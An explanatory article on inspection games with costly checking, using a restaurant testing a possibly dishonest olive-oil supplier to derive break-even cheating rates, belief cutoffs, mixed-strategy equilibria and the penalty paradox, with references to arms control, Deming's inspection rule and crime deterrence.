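# Inspection games with costly checking: how often to check a partner who may be honest

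## What an inspection game is and the example used throughout

An inspection game is a mathematical model of a conflict between two parties. One has a rule or promise to keep and something to gain by breaking it. The other can check whether the first has kept it, but checking takes money, time or staff, so it cannot check everything. Avenhaus and Krieger (2020), in *Inspection Games over Time*, distinguish this from ordinary quality control, where an engineer looks for random faults that nobody is trying to hide. In an inspection game, the violator acts with the inspector in mind. Akira Okada's foreword to the book gives traffic control, ticket inspection on trains and buses, and customs checks at airports as everyday examples.

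The subject grew out of Cold War arms control. Dresher (1962), in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, a memorandum for the American research institute RAND, studied an inspector who may examine only a fixed number of items or events, such as goods from an assembly line under a treaty limiting military production, or seismic events under a ban on nuclear tests. Avenhaus and Krieger think it was probably the first genuine inspection game in the open literature. Ferguson and Melolidakis, in *On the Inspection Game*, retell it as a game between a customs inspector and a smuggler in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The inspector can search on only some of a fixed number of days. The smuggler sees each search as it happens, knows how many remain, and may make at most one run.

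Maschler (1966), in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game*, dropped that last assumption, so that a single outcome can hurt both players, and let the inspector announce a random inspection plan in advance. Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues (1996), in *Inspection games in arms control*, divide work on arms control into three phases that followed the treaties: the test ban until 1968, the Non-Proliferation Treaty until about 1985, and then the agreements on intermediate-range missiles, conventional forces in Europe and chemical weapons. The survey *Inspection games*, by Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (2002), also covers applications to auditing and accounting, for example in insurance, and to environmental surveillance.

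Dresher's inspector has a limited number of inspections, which cost nothing to use. Many people who check on others can do so as often as they like, but each check costs them something.

### A buyer, a supplier and four outcomes

A restaurant orders a case of good olive oil. The supplier can send what it promised or fill the bottles with cheaper oil that looks the same. The restaurant can pay for a test before accepting the case. Reyniers and Tapiero (1995), in *Contract design and the control of quality in a conflictual environment*, modelled much the same situation in manufacturing, where a supplier chooses how much effort to put into quality and a producer chooses whether to inspect the supplier's materials.

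The party who may check is the *receiver* (elsewhere the inspector, auditor or principal), and the party who may cheat is the *sender* (the inspectee or agent). The sender is one of two types, and only the sender knows which. The *honest type* never cheats, whatever the chance of getting away with it. The reason, such as principle or having no cheap oil in stock, does not matter here. The *strategic type* cheats when it expects to gain from it. The receiver decides whether to test before learning what is in the bottles, and a test always reveals the truth.

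Seven quantities describe what is at stake. The amounts are invented, and any currency will do.

| Symbol | Meaning | Amount in the example |
|---|---|---|
| C | Cost of one check to the receiver | 10 |
| L | Loss to the receiver from undetected cheating | 100 |
| R | Recovery: the part of that loss which a successful check saves | 100 |
| K | Compensation to the receiver for detected cheating, on top of the recovery | 0 |
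| D | Value of detection, R + K | 100 |
| G | Gain to the sender from undetected cheating | 40 |
| F | Penalty: what a caught sender loses compared with acting honestly | 60 |

The cheap oil saves the supplier 40, and a restaurant that unknowingly serves it is 100 worse off. If the restaurant tests the oil and discovers that it is the cheap kind, it sends the case back and avoids the whole loss. The supplier then ends up 60 worse off than if it had delivered honestly, because it loses the sale, pays for the return and may lose the customer.

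Each player has two choices, so there are four outcomes. In the ordinary case, an honest delivery that nobody tests, both players have a payoff of zero. Every other payoff is a gain or loss relative to that case.

| | Receiver does not check | Receiver checks |
|---|---|---|
| **Sender acts honestly** | Receiver: 0<br>Sender: 0 | Receiver: −C = −10<br>Sender: 0 |
| **Sender cheats** | Receiver: −L = −100<br>Sender: G = 40 | Receiver: −L + R + K − C = −10<br>Sender: −F = −60 |

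The receiver's payoff in the right-hand column is −10 in both rows. A check costs 10 and recovers the whole loss if the sender cheated, with no compensation on top, so it works like insurance. Cheating gains the sender 40 but costs the receiver 100, which lowers their combined payoff. The players' interests are therefore only partly opposed, as in Maschler's version but not Dresher's. Both would rather have an honest, unchecked delivery than cheating that the receiver catches.

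Setting K to zero is a simplification that real rules often depart from. The New York State Senate's *Buyer's Right to Inspection of Goods*, a section of the state's commercial code, lets a buyer inspect goods before paying for or accepting them. The buyer pays for the inspection but may recover the expense from the seller if the goods do not conform and the buyer rejects them. Under that rule, a restaurant that caught its supplier cheating and rejected the goods could recover the 10 it spent on checking, so K would be 10.

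### Why no fixed choice is stable

Suppose first that the receiver is sure the sender is strategic. If the receiver tests every case, cheating brings the sender −60 and honesty brings 0, so the sender is honest. But then the receiver loses 10 a case on tests that never find anything, and does better to stop. Once the tests stop, cheating brings the sender 40 instead of 0, so the sender cheats. The receiver now loses 100 a case, which testing would cut to 10, and so goes back to testing. In each of the four cells in the table, one of the players would do better by changing their action.

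Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025), in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, describe the same cycle for citizens and police, which depends on three conditions. An undetected crime must benefit the offender (G > 0). A detected crime must leave the offender worse off than obeying the law (F > 0), or certain inspection would deter nobody. A successful inspection must be worth more than it costs (D > C), or the police would never inspect. The example meets all three conditions. Their inspector loses nothing from an undetected crime, so L does not appear in their table. The cycle is the same without L, because the inspector decides by comparing what an inspection recovers or earns with what it costs.

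In July 1997 the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* reported a complaint from Munich's city treasurer that ticket inspectors on the city's public transport brought in only about half of what they cost. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) uses the case to explain why checking very few passengers and checking all of them both work badly. A single inspector would collect many fines and easily earn his pay, but passengers all over the network would ride without tickets. If inspectors checked everybody, everybody would buy a ticket, and a large and expensive staff would collect no fines. The payoffs in the paper fit the notation above. The fare is both what a dodger gains (G) and what the transport company loses (L), and a successful check recovers it (R). The company receives the fine in place of the fare, so the amount by which the fine exceeds the fare is both the dodger's penalty (F) and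 the company's compensation (K).

How often a partner cheats depends in part on how often they are checked, so cheating should not be treated as a risk with a known frequency, the way a shopkeeper allows for breakages. Tsebelis (2014), in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis*, first published in 1989, called this mistake the Robinson Crusoe fallacy. Whether to go out without an umbrella is a problem for decision theory, because the decision does not affect the chance of rain, but whether to speed when the police may be patrolling is a game against a rational opponent, and the chance of meeting a patrol depends in part on how many people speed. Similarly, a restaurant that stops testing because of last year's rate of bad deliveries has changed the conditions that produced that rate.

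### Mixed strategies and Nash equilibrium

Each player could exploit a fixed choice by the other, so both have reason to be unpredictable. A *mixed strategy* assigns a probability to each available choice. The receiver chooses a check rate ρ (rho), the probability of checking, and the strategic sender chooses a strategic cheating rate σ (sigma), the probability of cheating.

Players compare mixed strategies by their expected payoffs, the average over the possible outcomes weighted by probability. If the receiver tests one case in four, a strategic sender who cheats expects ¾ × 40 − ¼ × 60 = 15, which is better than the 0 from honesty. If the receiver tests half the cases, the sender expects 20 − 30 = −10 from cheating, which is worse than honesty. At some check rate between these two, the sender does equally well either way.

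A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can do better by changing strategy alone. It can still be a poor outcome for everyone. Von Stengel (2016) explains in *Recursive Inspection Games* that the equilibrium has to be mixed in a game with the circular preferences described above. A player randomises willingly only if both options are equally good, since otherwise they would always choose the better one. The equation that makes the options equally good is the *indifference condition*. The sender's payoffs depend on the receiver's check rate, so the receiver's rate must make the sender indifferent, and likewise the sender's rate must make the receiver indifferent. Solving these two equations gives the equilibrium rates.

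The smallest interesting case of Dresher's game has two nights and one search. The inspector gets 1 point for catching the smuggler, 0 if the smuggler gets through, and half a point if the smuggler never tries. An inspector who always searches on the same night leaves the other unguarded. Suppose the inspector instead searches on the first night with probability ⅓ and otherwise on the second. A smuggler who goes on the first night then gives the inspector ⅓ of a point on average. A smuggler who waits finds the second night unguarded one time in three and gets through. Otherwise the smuggler stays at home and the inspector gets half a point, so the inspector's average is again ⅔ × ½ = ⅓. The smuggler does equally well either way and so cannot exploit the inspector's strategy.

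Players in these games do not have to choose at random. Ishikawa and Fontanari treat the probabilities as shares of a population, so a cheating rate of 10 per cent means that one citizen in ten offends. In their model, people copy others who are doing better, and when the populations are very large, the two shares keep circling the equilibrium without settling on it. A mixture can also come from small differences that the other side cannot see, such as how busy the kitchen is when the oil arrives. For a strategic sender, it matters only that the next test is unpredictable.

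### The honest type and Bayes' rule

In his account of the Munich trains, Avenhaus deliberately left moral considerations aside and assumed that passengers pay when paying is cheaper. He also considered people who break the rule by accident, such as monthly ticket holders who leave their ticket at home, and found that they hardly change the result. A sender who would not cheat even if nobody ever checked is different, because the check rate does not affect what that sender does. In Tsebelis's contrast, the receiver faces an opponent only in the strategic type, while the honest type is a fixed fact about the world, like the weather.

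The receiver's *belief in honesty*, written λ (lambda), is the probability it gives to facing the honest type. Everything above about the cycle took λ to be 0. With a positive λ, cheating requires both that the sender is strategic and that a strategic sender chooses to cheat, so the *overall cheating rate* is

q = (1 − λ)σ.

If the restaurant is 60 per cent confident that its supplier is honest by nature, and a strategic supplier would cheat half the time, then q = 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, or one bad case in five. A strategic sender controls σ, but the receiver uses q, the chance that this particular case is bad, to decide whether to pay for a test. Both players know λ and all the payoffs, and the only private information is the sender's type.

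A test can also tell the receiver something about the sender. *Bayes' rule* is the formula for revising a probability when evidence comes in: multiply the prior probability of each possibility by how likely that possibility made the evidence, then rescale so that the results add up to 1. Suppose the restaurant tests the case and the oil is good. An honest supplier was certain to send good oil, and a strategic one had a chance of 1 − σ of doing so. The revised belief is

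λ′ = λ / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − σ)) = 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.75.

One good result raises the belief λ from 0.6 to 0.75. It does not prove that the supplier is honest, since half of the strategic suppliers would also have passed. A single bad result lowers λ to 0, because the honest type never cheats. A restaurant that skips the test and never finds out what it served has no new evidence, so its belief stays at 0.6.

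## When a check is worth its cost, and why there is a belief cutoff

A restaurant that expects one bad case in five can pay 10 for a test or skip it. To compare the two, we assume for now that a strategic supplier cheats at some fixed rate σ, whatever the restaurant does. The next section covers how the supplier responds to testing.

### The break-even cheating rate

If the receiver does not check, it loses L whenever the sender cheats, so its expected payoff is −qL. If it checks, it pays C for certain, and with probability q it suffers the loss but gets back the value of detection, D. Its expected payoff is then −C − qL + qD. The difference between the two is the net gain from checking:

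qD − C = (1 − λ)σD − C.

The loss L has dropped out, as it did from the cycle of checking and cheating. For the restaurant with q = 0.2, the net gain is 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10 per case.

The gain is zero when q equals the *break-even cheating rate*,

q* = C/D,

which is 10/100, or 10 per cent, in the example. If the restaurant expects more than one bad case in ten, it should test, and if it expects fewer, it should not. Suppose the supplier took back only some of the bottles, so that a test recovered 40 instead of 100. The break-even rate would rise to 25 per cent, although the cheap oil would do exactly as much harm as before.

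If the cheating rate does not respond to checks, a receiver who checks with probability ρ gains ρ(qD − C) on average. This gain is linear in ρ, so the best check rate is 1 when q is above the break-even value q* = C/D and 0 when q is below it. At q*, all check rates are equally good. The receiver therefore gains nothing by checking half the cases instead of choosing to check all or none.

### Why the gain crosses zero only once

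Raising λ moves probability from a sender who may cheat to one who never does, while the price of a test stays where it was. Each extra 0.1 of belief in honesty lowers the net gain by 0.1 × σD, which is 10 if strategic suppliers always cheat and 5 if they cheat half the time. A quantity that only ever falls can pass through zero at most once. Setting the gain to zero and solving for λ gives the *belief cutoff*:

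λ* = 1 − C/(σD).

If strategic suppliers always cheat, the cutoff is 1 − C/D = 0.9, so the restaurant should keep testing until it is 90 per cent sure that its supplier is honest by nature. The cutoff is lower if strategic suppliers cheat less often.

| Strategic cheating rate σ | Net gain from checking at λ = 0 | Belief cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 0.8 |
| 0.2 | 10 | 0.5 |
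| 0.05 | −5 | None: never check |

In the last row, even a supplier known to be strategic cheats too rarely to justify the test.

The net gain changes sign only once as the belief rises, a property economists call *single crossing*. You can check for it in any model of this kind in three steps.

1. Write the net gain from checking as a function of λ. Here it is (1 − λ)σD − C.
2. Differentiate with respect to λ. Here the derivative is −σD, which is negative at every λ as long as strategic senders sometimes cheat.
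3. Find the sign at each end. At λ = 1 the gain is −C, because a check on a sender who is certainly honest finds nothing. At λ = 0 it is σD − C, which is positive if σ is above C/D.

The gain from checking always falls as the receiver's trust rises, so if it is positive at zero trust and negative at full trust, there is exactly one cutoff. If the gain is negative at both ends, the receiver never checks. It cannot be positive at both ends, however small the cost, so a check is never worth its cost when trust is high enough.

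The second step requires the gain to fall as λ rises, which is more than single crossing needs. A gain that rose and fell several times while positive, then dropped through zero once, would also give a single cutoff. But a falling gain is easy to verify, and it requires only that the overall cheating rate q fall as λ rises while C and D stay fixed.

### Deming's all-or-none rule

Manufacturers used the same break-even rate without game theory. The best-known version is in chapter 15 of W. Edwards Deming's 1986 management book, *Out of the Crisis*.

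Deming considers a factory that builds a product from purchased parts and tests every finished product before it leaves the plant. A defective part always makes the product fail that test, a good part never does, and the supplier provides spare parts to replace bad ones. Deming writes k₁ for the cost of inspecting one part, k₂ for the cost of taking apart, repairing and retesting a product that failed because of one bad part, and p for the fraction of incoming parts that are defective. Inspecting every part costs k₁ per part, and inspecting none costs k₂ per bad part. The cost of replacing bad parts is the same either way, so it drops out of the comparison, as L did above. Inspecting every part is therefore cheaper if p is greater than k₁/k₂. In the notation used here, k₁ is C, k₂ is D and p is q.

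Deming's rule is to inspect everything if even the best lot has a defect rate above k₁/k₂, and nothing if even the worst lot has a rate below it. The rule also covers lots that fall on both sides of k₁/k₂, provided that the supplier's process is in *statistical control*, meaning that the defect rate is steady and lots differ only by chance. The factory then needs to know only the average defect rate. Because it already knows the rate at which each remaining part will be bad, a sample gives it no information about the rest of the lot. A sample therefore cannot change what the factory should do with the rest, so there is no reason to inspect only some of the parts.

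SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005), a newsletter, goes through two of the book's examples. In the first, a television maker pays $0.30 to test an integrated circuit and $30 to repair a set with a bad one, so the break-even rate is 1 per cent. Only 0.015 per cent of the circuits were bad, yet the company tested them all. Each test saved less than half a cent in repairs on average, and with 60 circuits in each set the waste came to $17.76 per television. In the second, a department store can inspect a transaction for $0.25, while an error costs $500 to correct later, so the break-even rate is 0.05 per cent. The actual error rate is 0.1 per cent, so the store should inspect everything, although that rate would be far too low to justify testing the circuits.

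The decision to check can depend heavily on D, which is usually the hardest quantity to estimate. Michel Baudin's *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives* (2017), a blog post on manufacturing, accepts Deming's formula but points out that most of the cost of letting a defect through is damage to the company's reputation, which is difficult to quantify. Deming himself thought it impossible to estimate the business lost through dissatisfied customers. The television maker didn't need a precise estimate, because a bad circuit would have to cost it $2,000, not $30, before testing was worthwhile. The store's decision is more sensitive to D, since it would reverse if an error cost less than $250. For the restaurant, raising the value of detection from 50 to 500 lowers the break-even rate from 20 per cent to 2 per cent and raises the belief cutoff for a type that always cheats from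 0.8 to 0.98.

According to Baudin's blog, factories that follow this approach skip inspection for approved items from suppliers they trust, and inspect every unit of new items and of anything from suppliers they do not trust. This rule amounts to a belief cutoff. Sampling adds little assurance when a supplier has a very good record. If 3 of the last million parts were defective, a new lot of 1,000 has a 99.6 per cent chance of being free of defects. Testing 260 of the parts and finding them all good raises the chance that the rest are free of defects to only 99.7 per cent, and reaching 99.9 per cent takes 760 good results.

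Deming insisted that a factory should skip inspection only if it knows from past performance that its supplier's defect rate is below the break-even point. Even then, it should look at deliveries now and then and compare them with the supplier's own charts. In the restaurant example, a belief of 0.95 justifies skipping the test only if there is good evidence for the 0.95. Close to the break-even point, where inspecting everything and inspecting nothing cost about the same, Deming would inspect everything to collect information faster. The formula (1 − λ)σD − C omits this benefit because it counts only what a check saves on the case in hand.

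The all-or-none result also fails if the quality of deliveries swings widely and unpredictably across the break-even point, which Deming called a state of chaos. Partial checking then makes sense because the result of one check changes the estimate for unchecked items in the same lot. Deming recommended rules that Joyce Orsini worked out in a 1982 doctoral dissertation. Under these rules, the inspector checks everything if a missed defect costs at least 1,000 times as much as an inspection, and nothing if it costs less than 10 times as much. In between, the inspector tests 200 items, accepts the rest if all 200 are good, and inspects the rest if any are bad. Similarly, if a supplier's type stays the same from one delivery to the next, checking one delivery changes the estimate for later ones.

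### When the receiver can also refuse the deal

So far the restaurant has had to buy the oil, with or without a test. In most dealings it could also buy nothing, and that may be its best choice if it is suspicious enough.

With this option, we now measure payoffs relative to refusing the deal, which is worth 0 to the receiver. An honest deal is worth V = 50. If the restaurant unknowingly serves cheap oil, it ends up L = 100 worse off than if it had refused. If a test finds cheap oil, the restaurant can send the case back and end up as well off as if it had refused, less the cost of the test. A successful check therefore still saves 100.

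| | Sender acts honestly | Sender cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **Refuse** | 0 | 0 |
| **Accept without checking** | V = 50 | −L = −100 |
| **Check, and accept only if good** | V − C = 40 | −C = −10 |

Checking is better than accepting blindly if q is greater than C/L, which is the old break-even rate of 10 per cent. It is better than refusing if the expected value of the good deals it lets through exceeds its cost, (1 − q)V > C. That means q must be less than 1 − C/V, or 80 per cent. So checking is the best of the three choices only when

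C/L < q < 1 − C/V.

If the strategic type always cheats, q is 1 − λ, and the restaurant tests when its belief in honesty is between 0.2 and 0.9. Above 0.9 it buys without testing. Below 0.2 it does not buy, because a test would cost 10 and find an acceptable case less than one time in five.

| Belief in honesty λ | Accept without checking | Check | Best choice without a check | Gain from checking over that choice |
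|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −85 | −5 | Refuse: 0 | −5 |
| 0.2 | −70 | 0 | Refuse: 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −25 | 15 | Refuse: 0 | 15 |
| 0.67 | 0 | 23 | Either: 0 | 23 |
| 0.8 | 20 | 30 | Accept: 20 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 35 | 35 | Accept: 35 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 42.5 | 37.5 | Accept: 42.5 | −5 |

The values in the last column rise until λ = ⅔ and then fall. Up to ⅔, a restaurant that could not test would refuse the oil, so a test is useful because it may find a good case that the restaurant would otherwise have missed. This becomes more likely as λ rises. Above ⅔, the restaurant would buy anyway, so a test is useful only for catching a bad case, which becomes less likely as λ rises. The gain is greatest at ⅔, where the restaurant is undecided between buying and refusing, and there is a cutoff on each side.

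Lukyanov and Safaryan (2026), in *Persuasion under the Threat of Verification*, derive the same shape for an audience that can verify a sender's information before accepting or rejecting a proposal. They write μ for the belief that the proposal is good and t for the belief at which a receiver would accept it without checking. The value of learning the truth is

2 · min{(1 − t)μ, t(1 − μ)},

where "min" means the smaller of the two expressions. The first rises with μ and applies while the receiver would otherwise reject. The second falls with μ and applies once the receiver would otherwise accept. With t = ⅔ this is the restaurant's tent in other units, before the cost of the test comes off. Receivers inspect when their cost is no higher than this value.

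*Information Design with Costly State Verification* (Yang, 2024) gives a numerical example of how large the value of a check can be at its peak. An online platform sells a product for 0.6 whose quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and recommends it whenever the quality is above 0.2. Recommended products have an average quality of 0.6, so a customer who cannot check is indifferent between buying and not buying. But half of these products are worth less than their price, by 0.2 on average. A check that succeeds nine times in ten is therefore worth 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.09 to the customer, and in the example it costs 0.01.

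The two cutoffs move closer together as the test becomes more expensive. A test costing 30 would be worth buying only for beliefs between 0.6 and 0.7. The cutoffs meet when C equals VL/(V + L), which is about 33 in the example. If the test costs more than that, the restaurant never tests, and it buys if λ is above ⅔ and refuses otherwise.

The lower cutoff can also disappear while the upper one remains. If the strategic type cheats only half the time, q can never exceed 50 per cent, and refusing is better than checking only when q is above 80 per cent. The restaurant then tests at every belief up to 0.8. Refusing makes sense only against a type that cheats more than 80 per cent of the time.

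Infrequent checks don't necessarily indicate trust. A restaurant that never tests a supplier's oil may trust that supplier completely, or it may have stopped buying from it.

### Other cases without a single cutoff

If the receiver cannot act on what it learns, there is no cutoff. Suppose the restaurant has signed a contract to take the oil and pay for it whatever the quality, with no compensation. A test would still reveal the truth, but R and K would both be zero, so D would be zero and the net gain would be −10 at every belief. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (2026) states the general principle for a buyer's agent that can pay to inspect before accepting an offer. The value of inspecting is the expected payoff from deciding with the evidence minus the expected payoff from deciding without it. It is positive only if the evidence might change the decision. If the price already reveals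 everything the evidence would show, inspection has no value, even when the price is high and looks suspicious.

The gain from checking can also rise with trust when more is at stake with a trusted partner. A restaurant may order a few bottles from a supplier it doubts and a whole year's oil from one it trusts. Suppose one test covers the whole order, and the value of detection grows with the order as D = 400λ. If the strategic type always cheats, the net gain from the test is

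400λ(1 − λ) − 10.

This is −10 at λ = 0 and λ = 1, and reaches 90 at λ = 0.5. The restaurant should test except when its belief is below about 0.03, where the order is tiny, or above about 0.97, where cheating is very unlikely. Between 0.03 and 0.5, greater trust makes a test more valuable because the order grows faster than the risk shrinks. Single crossing is guaranteed if the product (1 − λ)D falls as λ rises. At λ = 0.5, this means D must not grow by more than about 2 per cent for each extra 0.01 of belief. At λ = 0.9, where less doubt remains, D could grow by up to about 10 per cent.

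Yang allows deliveries of any quality, not just good or bad. If the buyer would accept without checking, the benefit of a successful check is the probability that quality falls short of the price, multiplied by the average shortfall in those cases. This benefit falls when the whole distribution of quality shifts upwards, so the argument for checking less as quality improves still holds. But the buyer can no longer decide whether to check from average quality alone. In the example with refusal, a belief of 0.85 makes an unchecked case worth 27.5 on average, and a test adds 5 to that after its cost. If another supplier's oil were always middling and always worth 27.5 to the restaurant, no test result could lead the restaurant to send it back, so a test would waste 10. When there are more than two kinds of delivery, λ and σ no longer describe everything the restaurant is unsure about, because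 it also has to know how bad the bad cases are.

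## Solving for the check rate when the partner can choose to cheat

A strategic supplier adjusts its cheating to the restaurant's testing, and the restaurant adjusts its testing to the cheating. In a Nash equilibrium, the check rate and the cheating rate are best responses to each other.

### The two indifference conditions

Suppose first that the restaurant is certain its supplier is strategic, so λ = 0. Honesty is worth 0 to the supplier. If the restaurant tests with probability ρ, cheating brings the supplier G when there is no test and costs it F when there is one. The supplier is indifferent when

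(1 − ρ)G − ρF = 0.

Collecting the terms in ρ gives G = ρ(G + F), so

ρ* = G/(G + F) = 40/(40 + 60) = 0.4.

At this rate, a supplier who cheats expects to gain 0.6 × 40 = 24 from untested cases and lose 0.4 × 60 = 24 from tested ones.

The restaurant is indifferent when a test saves, on average, exactly what it costs. That means qD − C = 0, or

q* = C/D = 10/100 = 0.1.

This is the same break-even cheating rate that served as the threshold for deciding whether to test a supplier with fixed habits. When the supplier responds to testing, cheating settles at this rate. Since this supplier is certainly strategic, q equals σ, so the supplier cheats in 10 per cent of cases.

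Over 100 cases, the restaurant spends 400 on 40 tests, which catch 4 of the 10 bad cases. It unknowingly serves the other 6 and loses 600. The total cost is 1,000, or 10 per case. Testing all 100 cases would also cost 1,000, as would testing none and serving all 10 bad cases. The restaurant cannot do better by changing its check rate.

The check rate depends only on the sender's payoffs, and the cheating rate depends only on the receiver's, because a player mixes only when the other player's behaviour makes its two options equally good. If cheap oil became more profitable and G rose from 40 to 90, the supplier would still cheat in 10 per cent of cases, but the restaurant would have to test 60 per cent of them instead of 40. If the price of a test doubled to 20, the restaurant would still test 40 per cent of cases, but the supplier would cheat in 20 per cent.

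Rasmusen (1992), in *Comment on Tullock, Hechter, and Wildavsky*, gives an example from American football. An attacking captain chooses between passing and running, and the defence chooses which to guard against. Suppose the captain becomes jealous of the attention the crowd gives the players who catch his passes. In equilibrium he still passes on 4 plays out of 15, but the defence, knowing he is reluctant to pass, guards against passes less often.

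The check rate also stays the same if the sender's gain and penalty grow in proportion. With G = 80 and F = 120, it is still 0.4. In von Stengel's game with a limited number of inspections, the penalty is a fixed multiple of what the violation would have earned, and the inspector's equilibrium rate does not depend on that amount.

### Why an indifferent player would keep to its rate

If all check rates are equally good for the restaurant, it has no obvious reason to choose 40 per cent. Chiarini and Marzano (2016), in *Is the Severity of the Penalty an Effective Deterrent?*, raise this problem for tax evasion. They add the mixed strategies to the payoff table as an extra row and column. A taxpayer who expects the tax agency to mix gets the same payoff from evading, paying or randomising, so Chiarini and Marzano see no reason to find the equilibrium attractive.

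The usual answer comes from the game theorist John Harsanyi, who showed in 1973 that small private differences between situations can replace randomising. Suppose the cost of a test varies between 9 and 11 from day to day, depending on how busy the kitchen is, and only the restaurant knows the day's figure. The supplier's gain from cheating varies between 38 and 42, and only the supplier knows it. All values in each range are equally likely. In equilibrium, the restaurant tests whenever a test costs less than about 9.82, which happens on 41 per cent of days. The supplier cheats whenever its gain is above about 41.6, which happens on 9.8 per cent of days. Neither side randomises, and each almost always strictly prefers one action. As the ranges shrink, the two rates approach 40 and 10 per cent.

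Chiarini and Marzano accept this interpretation, but their version gives each player only two possible private values, each with probability one half. Half of the taxpayers would then evade regardless of the payoffs, so this version cannot reproduce rates such as 0.4 and 0.1. Reproducing them requires a continuous range of values.

### Adding the honest type

Now let the restaurant give some probability λ to facing the honest type. The sender's condition does not change, because only a strategic sender has a decision to make, and that sender's payoffs do not depend on λ. The receiver's condition does not change either, because it concerns the overall cheating rate q. But q is now (1 − λ)σ, so the strategic type has to cheat more often to keep it at 10 per cent:

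σ = q*/(1 − λ) = C/((1 − λ)D).

A probability cannot exceed 1, so this solution holds only when λ is at most 1 − C/D, or 0.9. This value is the belief cutoff for a strategic type that always cheats, and it divides the equilibrium into two regions.

When λ is below 0.9, the receiver checks at the constant rate ρ* = 0.4, and the strategic type cheats at the rate q*/(1 − λ). When λ is above 0.9, fewer than 10 per cent of cases are bad even if every strategic sender cheats, so the receiver never checks and the strategic type always cheats. When λ is exactly 0.9, the strategic type always cheats and the receiver is indifferent between checking and not checking. The receiver may then check at any rate from 0 to 0.4, since a higher rate would make the strategic type prefer honesty.

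| Belief in honesty λ | Strategic cheating rate σ | Overall cheating rate q | Check rate ρ | Receiver's average loss per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 to 0.4 | 10 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 0.05 | 0 | 5 |

Below the cutoff, more trust (a higher λ) makes strategic suppliers cheat more often but does not change the check rate. Suppose λ rises from 0.5 to 0.8 and strategic suppliers keep cheating one time in five. Only 4 per cent of cases would then be bad, so a test costing 10 would save 4 on average. The restaurant would stop testing, every strategic supplier would start to cheat, and 20 per cent of cases would be bad, so the restaurant would want to test again. The two sides are in balance only when strategic suppliers cheat half the time, which brings the overall share of bad cases back to 10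 per cent.

Rasmusen's football example has the same structure if the defence thinks it is equally likely to face a jealous captain or an ordinary one. The jealous captain never passes, just as the honest type never cheats. The ordinary captain passes on 8 plays out of 15, twice the usual rate, so the defence still faces a pass on 4 plays out of 15 on average.

The row for λ = 0.8 can describe a population of 100 suppliers, of whom 80 are honest by nature and 20 are strategic. Each of the 20 might cheat half the time, or 10 might always cheat and the other 10 never. Osborne (2004), in *An introduction to game theory*, treats these two readings as equivalent, and the restaurant faces the same risk in both.

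Greater trust in the supplier doesn't reduce the restaurant's losses until that trust passes the cutoff. The restaurant loses 10 per case whether it knows the supplier is strategic or is 80 per cent sure the supplier is honest. With either supplier, it tests 40 per cent of cases and finds cheap oil in a tenth of those it tests, so an outsider who counted the tests and the bad results could not tell the two relationships apart.

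When its belief passes the cutoff of 0.9, the restaurant is better off but may serve more bad oil. Below the cutoff, it unknowingly serves 6 bad cases in 100. At a belief of 0.91 it no longer tests, so it serves all 9 bad cases in 100, but its loss is 9 per case instead of 10 because it pays for no tests. The number of bad cases served falls below 6 again only when the belief is above 0.94. The strategic supplier gains most from the change. It earns no more than an honest supplier at any belief below 0.9, and 40 more per case above it.

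### Why there is no other equilibrium

For beliefs below 0.9, the check rate must be exactly 0.4. If the receiver checked more often, a strategic sender would always be honest, so checks would find nothing and the receiver would do better to stop. If the receiver checked less often, a strategic sender would always cheat, so more than 10 per cent of cases would be bad and the receiver would do better to check them all. A receiver who checks only some cases must be indifferent between checking and not checking, so q must be 0.1, which determines σ.

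When the receiver puts the probability that the partner is honest above 0.9, the overall cheating rate is below 10 per cent whatever the strategic type does, so the receiver never checks and the strategic type cheats every time. Each belief therefore has exactly one equilibrium, except 0.9, where a range of check rates is possible.

### The penalty paradox

Suppose the supplier's trade association starts fining members caught cheating, raising F from 60 to 160. The sender's condition gives a new check rate of 40/(40 + 160) = 0.2, half the old rate. The receiver's condition does not contain F, so 10 per cent of cases are still bad.

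The fine deters the supplier at first. While the restaurant still tests 40 per cent of cases, cheating brings 0.6 × 40 − 0.4 × 160 = −40, so the supplier becomes honest. The tests then find nothing, and the restaurant cuts back. Once it tests less than 20 per cent of cases, cheating becomes profitable again. In the new equilibrium, the restaurant spends 200 on 20 tests per 100 cases instead of 400 on 40. But it now serves 8 bad cases instead of 6 and loses 800 on them instead of 600, so its total cost is still 1,000. The supplier still earns no more from cheating than from honesty, so the fine has not changed either side's average payoff. At beliefs above 0.9 the fine has no effect, because the restaurant doesn't test.

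Tsebelis made this argument in 1989 as part of his case against treating a rational opponent like the weather, and applied it to regulation, economic sanctions and the theory of organisations. In *Penalty has no Impact on Crime*, Tsebelis (1990) contrasted it with existing theories of crime, some of which support better social conditions and others harsher penalties. He argued that the game supports a third approach, which is to reduce crime by changing the payoffs of the police. In the example, this means making tests cheaper or more valuable. If the price of a test fell from 10 to 5, the supplier would cheat in 5 per cent of cases instead of 10, and the restaurant's loss would halve. The restaurant's check rate would stay at 0.4, and the belief cutoff would rise to 0.95.

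### Objections to the paradox

Critics mostly accept that the result follows from the simple game but question how many real situations the game describes. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen (1992), in *Are Equilibrium Strategies Unaffected by Incentives?*, call it the "Payoff Irrelevance Proposition" and argue that it fails when the policy-maker moves first, as when a receiver announces a check rate in advance. They also show that when the players move at the same time, it holds only if the choices are discrete and the changes in payoffs are small enough.

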